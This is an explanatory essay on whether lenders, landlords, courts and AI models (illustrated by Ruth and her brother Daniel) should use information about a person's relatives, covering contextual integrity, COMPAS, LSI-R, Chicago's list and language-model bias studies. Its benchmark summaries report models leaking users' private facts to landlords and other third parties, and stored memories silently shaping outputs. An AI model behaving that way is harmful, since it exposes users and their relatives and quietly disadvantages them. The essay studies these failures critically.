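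The ruling doesn't support using relatives as statistical evidence. The housing authority did not argue that Rucker was more likely to use drugs because her daughter did. Her daughter lived with her, and the authority wanted to remove a risk to the neighbours. The offence was therefore more directly relevant to the tenancy than Daniel's default is to Ruth's loan. Daniel lives in another city, so a drug offence by him would not give a public landlord this ground for evicting Ruth unless he was visiting as her guest or was otherwise under her control.

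The statute permits eviction but doesn't require it. Housing authorities can consider how serious the offence was, what the tenant did to prevent it and how much the neighbourhood suffers from drug crime. Oakland dropped its case against Rucker once her daughter was in jail and no longer a threat to other tenants. Software that issued an eviction notice after every arrest in a tenant's household would remove this discretion.

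## The view that it depends on why the information was shared

Discrimination law treats a bank that refuses Ruth over Daniel's default much the same whether the bank found the default in a court record or in something she told her assistant in confidence. Many people would mind much more if the information came from the assistant. On their view, a decision may use information about a relative or friend only if the use fits the purpose for which someone shared it.

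### Contextual integrity

The main theory behind this view is contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built it on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which different areas of life have their own rules for distributing goods. Money may buy a car, for example, but should not buy votes. Nissenbaum argues that healthcare, family life and renting likewise each have norms about who may learn what, and that an information flow respects privacy if it follows them.

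Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy when tenants give building owners details of their finances, because this flow of information is appropriate. But a friend who tells other people about your troubled marriage violates your privacy, even though you told the friend freely.

Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is a condition on the flow, such as confidentiality. Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. When a camera replaces a passer-by, for instance, the people it films can no longer see who is watching them, so the flow is no longer reciprocal.

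Under the theory, a flow of information can be inappropriate even if people were notified and consented. But consent does affect people's judgments. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey, found that people's views of what happens to chatbot conversations depended mainly on the transmission principle, including whether the user had consented.

### A brother's addiction and a rental application

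Suppose Daniel is addicted to painkillers. In March, Ruth asks her AI assistant how to persuade him to get treatment, and the assistant saves a note about his addiction. In June, she asks it to help her apply for a flat where she will live alone.

Her question in March is an ordinary flow. People ask doctors, friends and helplines about their relatives' problems all the time. The saved note also fits its purpose in April, when she asks what to say to Daniel after a relapse. A letter to the landlord that mentioned his addiction would be a very different flow:

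| Parameter | Ruth's request for advice | The letter to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth | The assistant, on Ruth's behalf |
| Recipient | The assistant, as an adviser | The landlord |
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel, and Ruth as a possible tenant |
| Information type | A relative's health | A relative's health, as a sign of risk |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to help Daniel | To decide whether Ruth gets the flat |

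Landlords expect to see an applicant's income, but not her brother's medical history. The mismatch begins when the assistant retrieves the note for a task unrelated to Daniel's treatment, before it writes anything.

The assistant could still use other facts from the March conversation. When Ruth asks how much rent she can afford, it could subtract the $200 a month she sends Daniel, but it doesn't need the reason for the payments.

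The assistant can also harm Ruth without mentioning Daniel. It might write her a lukewarm letter or steer her towards worse flats. Suppose it also has to rate her reliability for the landlord's software. It could tell the landlord nothing about Daniel and still give her 6 out of 10 instead of 8 because of the note about his addiction.

It is less obvious how contextual integrity applies to this silent influence. Nissenbaum uses "flow" to mean information passing from one party to another, and the information about Daniel's addiction never leaves the assistant. One answer is that the assistant has two roles, so the note passes from Ruth's adviser to her letting agent. This fits Nissenbaum's definition of senders and recipients by the capacity in which they act. By the same reasoning, a company doctor should not pass an employee's diagnosis to the manager who decides on promotions, even though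 both work for the company.

Another answer is that the rating is new information about Ruth. Nissenbaum compares such inferences to steps up a food chain. She says the crucial question is whether the norms for the original data are sufficient for what someone infers from them. Ruth let the assistant know about Daniel's addiction, but that doesn't mean the assistant may conclude that she would be a bad tenant.

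Someone reading the assistant's letters would not reliably notice this influence. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a program to guess facts about a user stored in memory, such as health conditions, from routine answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At the same rate of false alarms, the program detected 14.0% of the facts, compared with 8.2% for a judge that looked only at what the text revealed. Memories can therefore affect text that doesn't mention them, though the study doesn't show whether the effects were bad for the user.

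### When one person's disclosure exposes another

Daniel may have his own complaint, because Ruth told the assistant about his addiction without asking him. This is the problem of interdependent privacy, which also arose in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the company collected data on the Facebook friends of people who had agreed to take a survey.

Hussain and colleagues review research that distinguishes improper sharing of such data from improper storage and improper processing. Processing includes inferences that reveal something about another person. Ruth's assistant could do any of the three, by showing the note to the landlord, keeping it too long or working out more about Daniel from it.

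Protecting Daniel's privacy would not necessarily protect Ruth from an associate penalty. The assistant could keep his addiction secret from the landlord and still lower her rating because of it. Daniel could also lose some privacy without Ruth losing anything, if the landlord read about the addiction and gave her the flat anyway.

### Tests of understanding and disclosure

Researchers have tested whether language models understand norms about sharing information and how often the models disclose things they shouldn't. None of the tests described here measures an associate penalty, because none compares decisions about a user made with and without an adverse fact about a relative.

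To handle Ruth's note well, an assistant would have to recognize that it concerns two people and judge where it may go. Hussain and colleagues tested this kind of understanding with *IDP-Bench*, published in June 2026. They used a language model to write 97 short scenarios in which someone might share data about several people, such as a group photo or a contact list. They then asked eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which date from 2024, nine questions about each scenario, in five wordings. Two language models marked the answers.

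Six of the eight models recognized more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to more than one person. They were less accurate at identifying the secondary subjects, the other people whom the data would expose. Llama-3.1-70B scored about 80% on this, and the rest scored about 74% or less. When asked whether sharing the data would be appropriate, the models gave the expected answer 60% to 96% of the time, and the two largest Qwen models did best.

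But the expected answer to that question was always no. A model that objected to everything would have scored 100%, and it would also have refused to help Ruth in March. The benchmark can't show whether models distinguish her request for advice from a letter exposing Daniel. It also doesn't test what models do, and Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers to privacy questions did not reliably predict their behaviour as agents.

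Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, came closer to Ruth's case. They invented ten users, gave models about 147 stored facts on each, and had the models write messages on the users' behalf to recipients including a landlord and a tenant-screening company. They counted how many of the facts that a model should sometimes withhold appeared, at least once in five attempts, in a message where they didn't belong. The share ranged from 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B. In one message about a lease, a model told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

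GPT-4o leaked the least, but it included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. Instructing GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to be more careful reduced both the leaks and the useful content.

The judge in these tests, another language model, counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. A letter that undersold Ruth because of Daniel's addiction, without mentioning it, would therefore be rated as private. The measure of useful content might detect the problem if the letter left out her income, but not if it only sounded unenthusiastic.

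The *CIMemories* data also has practical problems. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use it for the main experiments because many of the memories make sense only when read together. The paper also reports that a large part of the released dataset has no labels.

Relationship-aware memory is meant to solve the disclosure problem by letting users decide who may learn what. *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the user assigns contacts to levels of trust and decides which kinds of information each level may receive. Ruth could let her mother, but not her landlord, hear about Daniel's treatment.

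Sun and colleagues tested EP-Mem on ten invented life stories set in China. A model given a simple prompt and the full transcripts correctly judged who could learn a fact in 22% of 50 questions, compared with 68% when it used EP-Mem. In a separate task, the share of answers containing at least one forbidden fact fell from 74% to 18%.

EP-Mem removes or blurs forbidden facts before the model writes its answer, so it might also stop Daniel's addiction from affecting the letter to the landlord. It would probably help less when the assistant recommends flats to Ruth, because she is allowed to know everything in its memory. Sun and colleagues did not test either effect. Ruth alone sets the system's rules, so Daniel has no say in who learns about his addiction.

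If Ruth and Daniel shared an assistant, it might hold profiles of both. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) simulated conversations between two people and an agent in a virtual room, including 120 questions one person asked about the other. When the agent had only the questioner's profile, 3.3% of answers by the open model Qwen3.6 contained a fact the other person had not mentioned. These must have been coincidences. When it had both profiles, the figure was 45.3%. Many of the facts were harmless, such as a liking for television.

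Telling the model to use only what people had said aloud reduced these disclosures from 47.5% to 24.4% on questions about unmentioned facts. A stricter instruction reduced them to 8.8%, but the model then answered only 20.5% of questions about facts that the person had already mentioned, down from 75.0%. An assistant that followed the stricter instruction might refuse to discuss Daniel with Ruth even when he had told her everything.

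*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing purpose. Its agent traces where information came from and why it is needed before sharing it. In a pilot study without this protection, an agent asked to share volunteers' details revealed someone's recovery from addiction to a food bank coordinator. In the main tests, six unprotected models avoided privacy violations in only 13% to 53% of task sequences.

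Staab and colleagues scored only actions that changed something or reached other people, to avoid penalizing a model for its internal reasoning. This makes sense for protecting Daniel, but the assistant could decide to lower Ruth's rating during that unscored reasoning. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models apply or suppress a user's stored preferences when writing to third parties, but it doesn't cover stored facts about the user's relatives.

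### Disputed norms

Contextual integrity gives a clear answer about the letter because hardly anyone thinks landlords should see Ruth's private conversations. Its implications are less clear when a landlord asks for the information directly. Suppose landlords in her city start asking applicants whether they have a close relative with an addiction, and after ten years everyone expects the question. If "appropriate" just meant "customary", the theory would permit landlords to refuse Ruth because of her answer, since she would have given it to help them decide on her application.

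Critics have raised this problem in several forms. The sociologist James Rule argues that conscientious people could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the needs of vulnerable people. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, adds that if courts adopted the theory, companies could afford better arguments about what the norms are, so even neutral judges would tend to side with them.

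Nissenbaum replies that existing norms should be presumed justified but remain open to challenge. People can judge them by general moral and political considerations, and by how well they serve the purposes of the context. Ruth could argue that a landlord needs tenants who pay the rent and look after the flat, and that her own rental history is better evidence of whether she will do so than Daniel's health is. She could also say that people will stop seeking help for their relatives if they later have to report the problem to a landlord.

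But Diamantis points out that a company can defend a suspicious flow of information by arguing that it serves the goals of the context. A lender, for example, would say that predicting repayment is central to lending. The question is then whether a relative's problems predict anything and whether using them is fair. Contextual integrity helps Ruth most when information has moved from one setting to another without her agreement, and least when a lender openly asks for it.

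Software developers also need some way to represent the norms. *Position* (2025) criticizes researchers who apply the theory to language models for using laws or crowdsourced preferences in place of the norms and leaving out the values that the norms support. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that laws don't always reflect moral norms and that users' preferences can miss the collective side of privacy. The labels in *CIMemories* have a related weakness, because GPT-5 produced them by playing three types of people from privacy surveys. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels that all three agreed on, which leaves out disputed cases.

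An agent may not be able to tell which context it is in. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that agents can turn one instruction into actions across several services, and that researchers disagree about whether to revise contextual integrity or replace it. If Ruth asks her assistant to find her a home, it might check her budget, email landlords and ask her mother for a reference, and different norms would apply to each task. When the assistant is unsure, it could ask Ruth before mentioning Daniel, as the agent in *PrivacyFlow* can, but it can't ask her about an influence on its judgment that it hasn't noticed.

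## Does associate information predict conduct in courts, policing and child welfare?

A bank or court has little reason to use information about someone's relatives and friends, even if it was properly obtained, unless it predicts what that person will do. Courts, prisons and police forces are a good place to check whether it does, because they have collected facts about people's associates for decades and have also tracked new arrests and convictions.

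People whose friends have criminal records are also more likely to have records themselves, so a correlation between friends' records and reoffending isn't enough to show that the friends' records improve a prediction. Suppose Ruth is on probation for shoplifting and her brother has been to prison. Before counting his imprisonment against her, a court would need to know that, among people with the same record as Ruth, those with a brother who has been to prison reoffend more often.

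### Friends and parents in COMPAS

COMPAS is a questionnaire and scoring program that courts, prisons and probation services across the United States use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Some of its questions are about other people, such as whether a parent of the defendant ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends have been arrested. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), by the developer Northpointe, not all of these answers raise the risk score.

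COMPAS has risk scales, which predict reoffending, and needs scales, which help officers choose treatment or other support. The general recidivism scale draws on criminal history, drug involvement, early delinquency and criminal associates. The violent recidivism scale uses age, age at first arrest, past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and problems with work and education, but nothing about friends or relatives. Family criminality is only a needs scale. The *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) lists the same inputs and adds that the exact measures and formulas are proprietary. So a parent's jail term should not raise Ruth's risk scores, but friends with arrest records could raise her general recidivism score by an amount she can't calculate.

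A needs scale can still count against her informally. Officers see the scales displayed in a bar chart, and the guide describes the crudest way to read it as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good."

Having criminal associates correlates with reoffending. DCJS, New York's criminal justice agency, compared 19 COMPAS scales among people on probation and found that the criminal associates scale had the third-strongest correlation with rearrest, after past non-compliance and problems with education or work. Family criminality looks like a weaker predictor. Northpointe tested whether it predicted return to prison for breaking parole conditions among 6,485 California prisoners nearing release. It reported that people in the highest tenth for family criminality returned at about 1.5 times the rate of those in the lowest tenth, compared with about 2.5 times for work and education problems.

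Neither analysis held the person's own record constant, so neither answers the question about Ruth. The California outcome is also a problem because parole conditions often forbid contact with people who have criminal records. Someone from a family with many convictions can therefore break parole by going to a family dinner.

COMPAS remains lawful in American courts. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing, as long as the score does not determine the sentence.

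### The LSI-R and a fuller record

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which Canadian researchers developed in the 1980s, has 54 questions in ten groups, including one on family and one on companions. Every group adds points to a single risk score. Agencies reported using the LSI-R and related scales more than a million times in 2010.

The most useful test is in the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (2003), which followed 22,533 people on probation or released from prison. It measured how well each group of questions predicted a new felony by itself, and how much one more point changed the odds when scores on the other groups of questions stayed the same. In the table, AUC measures how well the answers rank reoffenders above other people, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

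| Group of questions | AUC by itself, any felony | Change in odds per point, any felony | Change in odds per point, violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 0.67 | +24% | +22% |
| Companions | 0.62 | +13% | +3% (not significant) |
| Family | 0.56 | −2% (not significant) | +4% (not significant) |

The full LSI-R score had an AUC of 0.66, so the 44 questions on other subjects did not make it more accurate than the ten on criminal history alone. This is partly because the LSI-R gives every question the same weight. Better weights could have produced more accurate predictions from the same answers.

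Someone who scored on all five companions questions would have about 84% higher odds of a new felony than someone who scored on none. That would raise a 20% risk to about 32%. None of the four family questions significantly improved the prediction of a new felony once the other questions were in the model. If these results held for Ruth, the court would have some reason to ask about the people she spends time with, but not about Daniel.

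But ten questions are a rough summary of a criminal record. When the Washington State Institute for Public Policy added age, sex and details from official records, such as the number and type of past convictions, the AUC for felonies rose from 0.66 to 0.77. The institute did not report whether the companions questions still helped in that larger model. Each point of the LSI-R total was still associated with 3% higher odds of a felony, but most of those points come from questions that aren't about friends.

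Washington later built a new instrument from "static" (historical) facts, such as past convictions. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (2007) found it more accurate than the state's previous tool. Better information about people's own pasts improved prediction considerably. I suspect it would also shrink the companions effect, since an interviewer's impression of someone's friends partly reflects what that person has done with them.

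Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. *Reliability and Validity Study of the LSI-R Risk Assessment Instrument, Final Report* (Austin, Coleman and colleagues, 2003) examined 1,006 paroled prisoners in Pennsylvania and found that only eight of the 54 questions were associated with reoffending and that many were unreliable. The researchers advised the parole board against using the LSI-R and suggested a shorter version. By contrast, *The Level of Service Inventory—Revised With English Women Prisoners* found that the questions about companions predicted reconviction in an analysis that also included the total score. Information about friends may therefore predict reoffending better for some groups of offenders than for others.

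The LSI-R is still on sale, though its publisher's product page, MHS's *LSI-R*, advises buyers to consider its successor instead.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The first version of a Chicago police risk score depended entirely on a person's associates. The Chicago Police Department and the Illinois Institute of Technology wanted to identify people at high risk of gun violence. For each person with an arrest record, their model counted the co-arrestees who later became homicide victims, and the homicide victims who had been arrested with any of the person's co-arrestees. A person's own arrests mattered only because they created these links.

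The model covered five years, gave recent links more weight, and used a curve on which each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the estimate was thousands of times the risk of the general public, and the developers capped it at 500 times. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, thought the extreme values probably reflected the shape of the curve more than real danger. In March 2013, after police staff had reviewed the scores, 426 people went on the list.

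Over the next year, three of them (0.7%) became homicide victims. The rate was about 0.4% among 17,754 other people with at least one link, and 0.03% among some 855,000 people with arrest records but no links. People with a link were therefore roughly 12 times as likely to be killed as arrestees without one. This is the strongest association in the criminal justice evidence, and biased policing can't easily explain it, because police record a murder regardless of who the victim's friends were.

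The 12-fold difference doesn't show that information about associates improves on predictions from a person's own record. Someone with twenty arrests has had more chances to be arrested alongside a future victim than someone with one, and the comparison doesn't account for this. Saunders and colleagues had detailed arrest histories, but they used them to study the effects of the list and did not test the model's accuracy.

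Predicting that someone will be killed is also different from predicting their conduct. A friend's murder may put someone in danger because the killers have a grievance against the whole group, even if that person has never held a gun. Such a link is a good reason to offer the person protection but a poor reason to treat them as a suspect.

The list missed nearly all the people it was meant to find. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were among the 426 people on it. How much the 423 false alarms mattered depended on what the police did with the names, and headquarters gave local commanders little guidance. In more than two thirds of the presentations that researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it.

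Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 with people who had similar scores and arrest histories but had not made the list. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though only nine listed people and five in the matched group were arrested for one. The police attributed this to their practice of looking at people on the list as possible suspects when a shooting happened.

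Fortune (2016) reported that the police said the evaluation covered an early version of the program, which had since "evolved greatly". The developers said that by the fourth version, 29% of the top 400 people were later involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.7%, which covered only homicide victims over 12 months. A closer comparison is the 6.8% of people on the first list who were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year.

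The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* describes the later scores as predictions that someone would be a "party to violence", as either a shooter or a victim. The program grew to score almost 400,000 people, according to Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern*. The same report says age was the most important factor, so the network of co-arrests was no longer the main one. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

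### Predicting arrests without predicting offending

Arrests, including those for shootings in Chicago, are an imperfect measure of conduct because an arrest requires both an offence and a police officer who connects someone to it. Anything that attracts police attention can therefore predict arrests, even if it is unrelated to how people behave.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with a brother in prison commit a burglary, and so do 100 of 1,000 people without one. The police know the first group's addresses and visit them after every local break-in, so they catch 40 burglars in that group and 20 in the other. The arrest rates are 4% and 2%. A model trained on these arrests would estimate that having a brother in prison doubles the risk, although both groups offend at the same rate. If the police then used the model to decide whom to visit, the next year's data would appear to confirm that estimate.

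Convictions, which the Washington analysis used, are a better measure because prosecutors must prove the offence. But courts convict only people the police have caught. White and non-white offenders with the same LSI-R score differed by about 10 percentage points in their rate of new felonies. These data can't show how much of the gap came from offending and how much from policing.

Distorted arrests also mean that a person's own record can reflect who they know. If officers stop Ruth more often because they know Daniel, she will have more arrests than a neighbour who behaves the same way. A score that used only her own arrests would still penalize her for her brother. Daniel's record would also look less informative than it is, because her arrests would already reflect it.

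### Households and siblings

Child welfare agencies have a better reason than lenders to look at relatives, since a child's safety depends on the adults at home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool searches county records about the child and other people named in the report, such as parents and siblings. The records can include earlier reports, time in the county jail and use of public mental health services. The tool combines them into a score from 1 to 20, which a call screener sees when deciding whether to send an investigator.

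A father's history of violence is directly relevant if he lives with the child, but the mother may face an investigation because of things only he did. A sibling's stay in a psychiatric ward is closer to Daniel's default, because it may be a sign of trouble in the family or just an illness.

The outcome is distorted here too, because the score estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years, not the chance that someone will hurt the child. The caseworkers and judges who decide can see many of the same records, so a jail term could predict removal because it worries them. County files also contain less about families who pay for private therapy than about families who use public clinics. Research on the county's decisions found that screeners often overrode the score, which made the gap between Black and white children smaller than the tool alone would have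 produced. The county still uses the tool. Its overall accuracy doesn't show how much the records of other household members add to its predictions.

Dutch police took a similar approach to children under 12. Their ProKid system assigned each child a level of concern based on police records of the child as a suspect, victim or witness, and on incidents at the child's address. So an older brother's arrests could raise concern about a child who had done nothing wrong. Today a system like this would have to comply with the EU's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling.

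Amsterdam has a list of about 600 people with records of serious crime, the Top600, and a second list, the Top400, of young people whom the city considers at risk of following them. The city has focused on younger siblings of people on the Top600, among others. It reportedly used a version of ProKid to choose some of the names on the Top400 and later dropped it. The programme combines help, such as support with school or housing, with closer police attention, so a boy on the list may get a tutor and also be stopped more often. A change in his number of arrests would not show whether the city had been right about him, because the extra stops could raise it and the tutoring could lower it.

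Immigration officials also ask about relatives. American law generally bars the spouse or child of someone found to have engaged in terrorist activity in the past five years, unless the spouse or child did not know about the activity or has renounced it. This is a fixed rule rather than a prediction. In December 2025 the US border agency proposed collecting far more information from visitors who don't need a visa, including the names, phone numbers, birth dates and birthplaces of their parents, siblings, spouses and children. Officials could use this data to confirm a traveller's identity, or software could use it to score the traveller on a relative's record. Evidence that the data identifies people accurately would not show that the scores are accurate. Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on AI risk profiling, which it considers discriminatory and potentially misleading,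 according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

### People whose contacts are unlike them

Even if information about associates improves predictions on average, it may make predictions worse for some people. Research on graph neural networks suggests who they might be. These networks make predictions from a map of who is connected to whom. They start with facts about each person and repeatedly combine them with facts about that person's contacts. After two rounds, the prediction for each person also draws on facts about friends of friends.

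Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, analyse a simple network that adds a person's own features to those of their contacts. Suppose one feature is +1 for people who keep to the terms of their probation and −1 for people who don't. For someone who will comply, the total is

total = 1 + d × (2h − 1)

where d is the number of contacts and h is local homophily, the share of those contacts who are in the same class as the person. If Ruth has eight contacts and six are like her, h is 0.75 and her total is 5. If only two are like her, h is 0.25 and her total is −3. The network would then predict that she will break the terms, even though her own feature was correct.

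Networks used in practice are more sophisticated, and some keep a person's own features separate from those of their contacts. Loveland and Koutra tested several on real data and compared their scores with that of a model given no information about contacts. One task was to predict which of 11,758 workers a crowdsourcing platform had banned. On a typical sample of workers, a network called GraphSAGE scored 0.10 higher than the model without contact information on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Among workers whose level of similarity to their contacts was rare in the training data, it scored 0.11 lower.

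The same network lost little or no accuracy on two other datasets, one on the jobs of social network users and the other on students' degree subjects. Both datasets already had many ties between unlike people. When the researchers rewired the connections so that most people had contacts like themselves, GraphSAGE's advantage over the contact-blind model fell by 0.12 to 0.35 on all three datasets for people with unusual contacts.

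The study also measured the gap between groups, such as men and women, in how often the model gave a particular prediction. For people with unusual contacts, this gap widened by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the original datasets and seven network designs. The results ranged from a widening of 13.6 points in the job data to a narrowing of 3.4 points in the student data.

Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, found that graph neural networks that don't assume people resemble their contacts could improve fairness by up to 25% in neighbourhoods where people differed. Weakening the information about group membership in people's own features helped networks that do make this assumption much less, because they amplified what remained.

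None of these datasets concerns crime or credit, so the figures can't be applied to courts. But the mechanism would apply to anyone who behaves differently from the people around them, such as a careful borrower from a family in debt or a law-abiding teenager whose brothers have been in prison. Overall accuracy can easily hide what happens to them. Suppose a model that ignores contacts is right for 80% of 1,000 people. Adding contacts raises this to 84% for the 900 who resemble their contacts and lowers it to 60% for the other 100. An agency would probably call this an improvement because the model is now right for 816 people instead of 800, even though it makes twice as many errors about the 100.

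### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would train two models on the same people. One would use everything relevant in each person's own record, in as much detail as Washington's official data, and the other would add facts about relatives and friends. Researchers would compare the models on people from a later period and report errors separately for people with good records whose associates have bad ones. They would also need to test relatives and friends separately, since the LSI-R results suggest the two may differ.

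It is harder to find an outcome that policing doesn't distort. Lending is easier to study in this respect because a payment is late whoever the borrower's friends are. In the phone-data study, contacts' arrears did not improve predictions once the model included the applicant's own behaviour. For crime, researchers could use confidential surveys in which people report their own offences, and for child welfare, they could use hospital records of serious injuries. People conceal offences, and doctors may be quicker to suspect some parents than others, but these flaws differ from those of arrest data, so comparing the results would be informative. If a brother's prison term predicted arrests but not self-reported offending, police attention would be the most likely explanation. If it predicted both to a similar degree, even after accounting for the person's own full record, the case for using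 it would be much stronger than it is now.

The researchers would also have to withhold the scores from police, judges and caseworkers until the study ended. In Chicago, officers had the list during the evaluation, and it helped determine whom they arrested.

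## Do language models penalize people for their relatives and associates?

A language model might count Daniel's default against Ruth even if the default predicts nothing about her, or ignore it even if it predicts a lot. Hardly anyone seems to have tested which happens. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers changed only a fact about an applicant's relative or friend, such as a parent's job, a spouse's race, a sibling's conviction or a friend's debt, and measured the effect on a model's decision.

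*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) includes a sample bail question in which a supportive family and the lack of known ties to organized crime both count in the defendant's favour. But the sample's purpose is to show a model how to write such questions, so it doesn't measure how much a defendant's family affects a model's answer.

### Sentencing and facts about other people

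*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a study of criminal sentencing in China, comes closest to a direct test. Hu, Xue and colleagues took 1,100 real judgments and varied one detail at a time. They told 16 models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, to act as the judge and give a sentence in months. Of the 65 details they varied, 38 describe someone other than the defendant: the victim, the prosecutor, the judge or the person defending the accused.

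None of these 38 details identifies the person as a relative of the defendant, although a few could describe one, because Chinese law allows a close relative to act as defender. A victim or a judge is not really an associate. The experiment can still show whether a model's decision about one person depends on an irrelevant fact about another.

At least one model did. The table compares results from GLM 4, a Chinese model from January 2024, when someone in the case had no savings and when that person had a million yuan. The percentages come from converting the study's regression coefficients.

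| Person with no savings | Change in the defendant's sentence |
|---|---|
| Defendant | −5.4% |
| Victim | −4.8% |
| Defender | −4.5% |
| Judge | +7.3% |

GLM 4 also gave sentences about 2% to 3% longer if the defender was gay or bisexual rather than heterosexual, or Muslim or Buddhist rather than atheist. Sentences were about 4% shorter if the defender was a farmer rather than a worker. Lengthening a sentence because of the defender's religion would be clear discrimination by association, but 3% of a five-year sentence is less than two months. The same models' sentences differed from real courts' sentences by more than five years on average, which would be a far bigger problem for most defendants.

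Some of these effects are probably noise. Hu and colleagues counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. They tested 96 comparisons per model, so chance alone should yield about ten significant results. They found significant effects for 27 of the 65 details in GLM 4, so more than half are likely to be real, but nobody can be sure which. The effects of savings have the strongest statistical support. The effects overall also differ in direction, so the study doesn't show a general tendency to punish defendants for the people around them.

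### Parents and family names

College admissions provide the best evidence on relatives. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, in *‘Rich Dad, Poor Lad’*, generated 30,000 applicant profiles that matched published statistics on American students. Four small open models from 2024 admitted or rejected them at 60 colleges. Each profile stated whether the applicant was a first-generation student, meaning that their parents had no college degree. Being a first-generation student helped applicants a great deal.

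The researchers measured the effect on the odds of admission, which are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection. With the other listed facts held constant, first-generation status (having parents without degrees) multiplied the odds by 1.9 to 10.3, depending on the model and the prompt. An applicant's 20% chance of admission would rise to 32% at the low end of this range and 72% at the high end. These figures cover three models, because the fourth, Llama 3.1, rejected nearly everyone. In Mistral and Qwen, first-generation status raised the odds more than moving up a fifth of the applicant pool in academic performance, which multiplied them by less than 3.

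Eligibility for a fee waiver, which depends on family income, multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 4.2. But the models slightly favored applicants from richer postcodes and private schools, which are weaker signs of family wealth.

So these models favoured disadvantaged applicants and penalized the children of graduates, who had lower odds than other applicants with the same academic performance. About two thirds of the models' short explanations that the researchers analysed mentioned first-generation status, typically as a point in favour of applicants who had it or against those who didn't. Asking for explanations generally reduced the effects of family background but seldom reversed them.

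American colleges often consider whether an applicant's parents went to college, since it puts the applicant's grades in context. The models may have learned to count this in an applicant's favour. A brother's default has no such conventional meaning. A model could treat it as a hardship that Ruth overcame or as a sign that she is a bad risk, and the admissions results don't show which. Those results also come from a regression on profiles that differed in many ways at once, not from matched pairs.

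A more recent experiment did use matched profiles, with surnames indicating the applicants' family background. In Chile, some surnames are strongly associated with the upper class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) gave eight models profiles that were identical except for the surname, which was either elite or common. The models, most of them recent and including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

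The surname made almost no difference. In five models, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit the study had set in advance for a practically unimportant effect. The results for two small GPT-5.4 models were too imprecise to judge. Llama 4 Maverick gave elite names an extra 0.15 points, also just under a tenth of a standard deviation.

This is the strongest evidence against an associate penalty in current models, but it covers only a subtle clue, a surname. Each profile also gave the models four kinds of relevant evidence about the candidate. A sentence about a brother's unpaid loan is much harder to overlook than a surname, and it seems more relevant to a loan decision than a surname does to a fellowship.

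### Stored profiles and earlier conversations

An assistant with user memory may have far more information about someone's family than a surname reveals. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether such information changes how well a model reasons about emotions. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 user profiles and gave them to 15 models, most released in 2024 or early 2025. One advantaged user was the child of Stanford professors and hosted gatherings of diplomats and journalists. The disadvantaged version of that user cared for disabled siblings and had a single mother who worked nights as a hospital janitor.

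The models then answered standard questions about other people, such as how Kevin will probably feel about an unexpected promotion. The user's background should not affect the answer, but six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users. DeepSeek-R1 was right 81.6% of the time for advantaged users and 76.6% for disadvantaged users. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was less accurate for advantaged users (58.7%) than for disadvantaged users (65.6%).

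If a similar gap affected financial advice, an assistant with information about Daniel's troubles might give Ruth worse answers without making a decision about her. But the profiles differed in more than family. In the example above, the advantaged user is a white man with a chair at an elite university and the disadvantaged user is a Black woman with insecure teaching jobs, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from their families.

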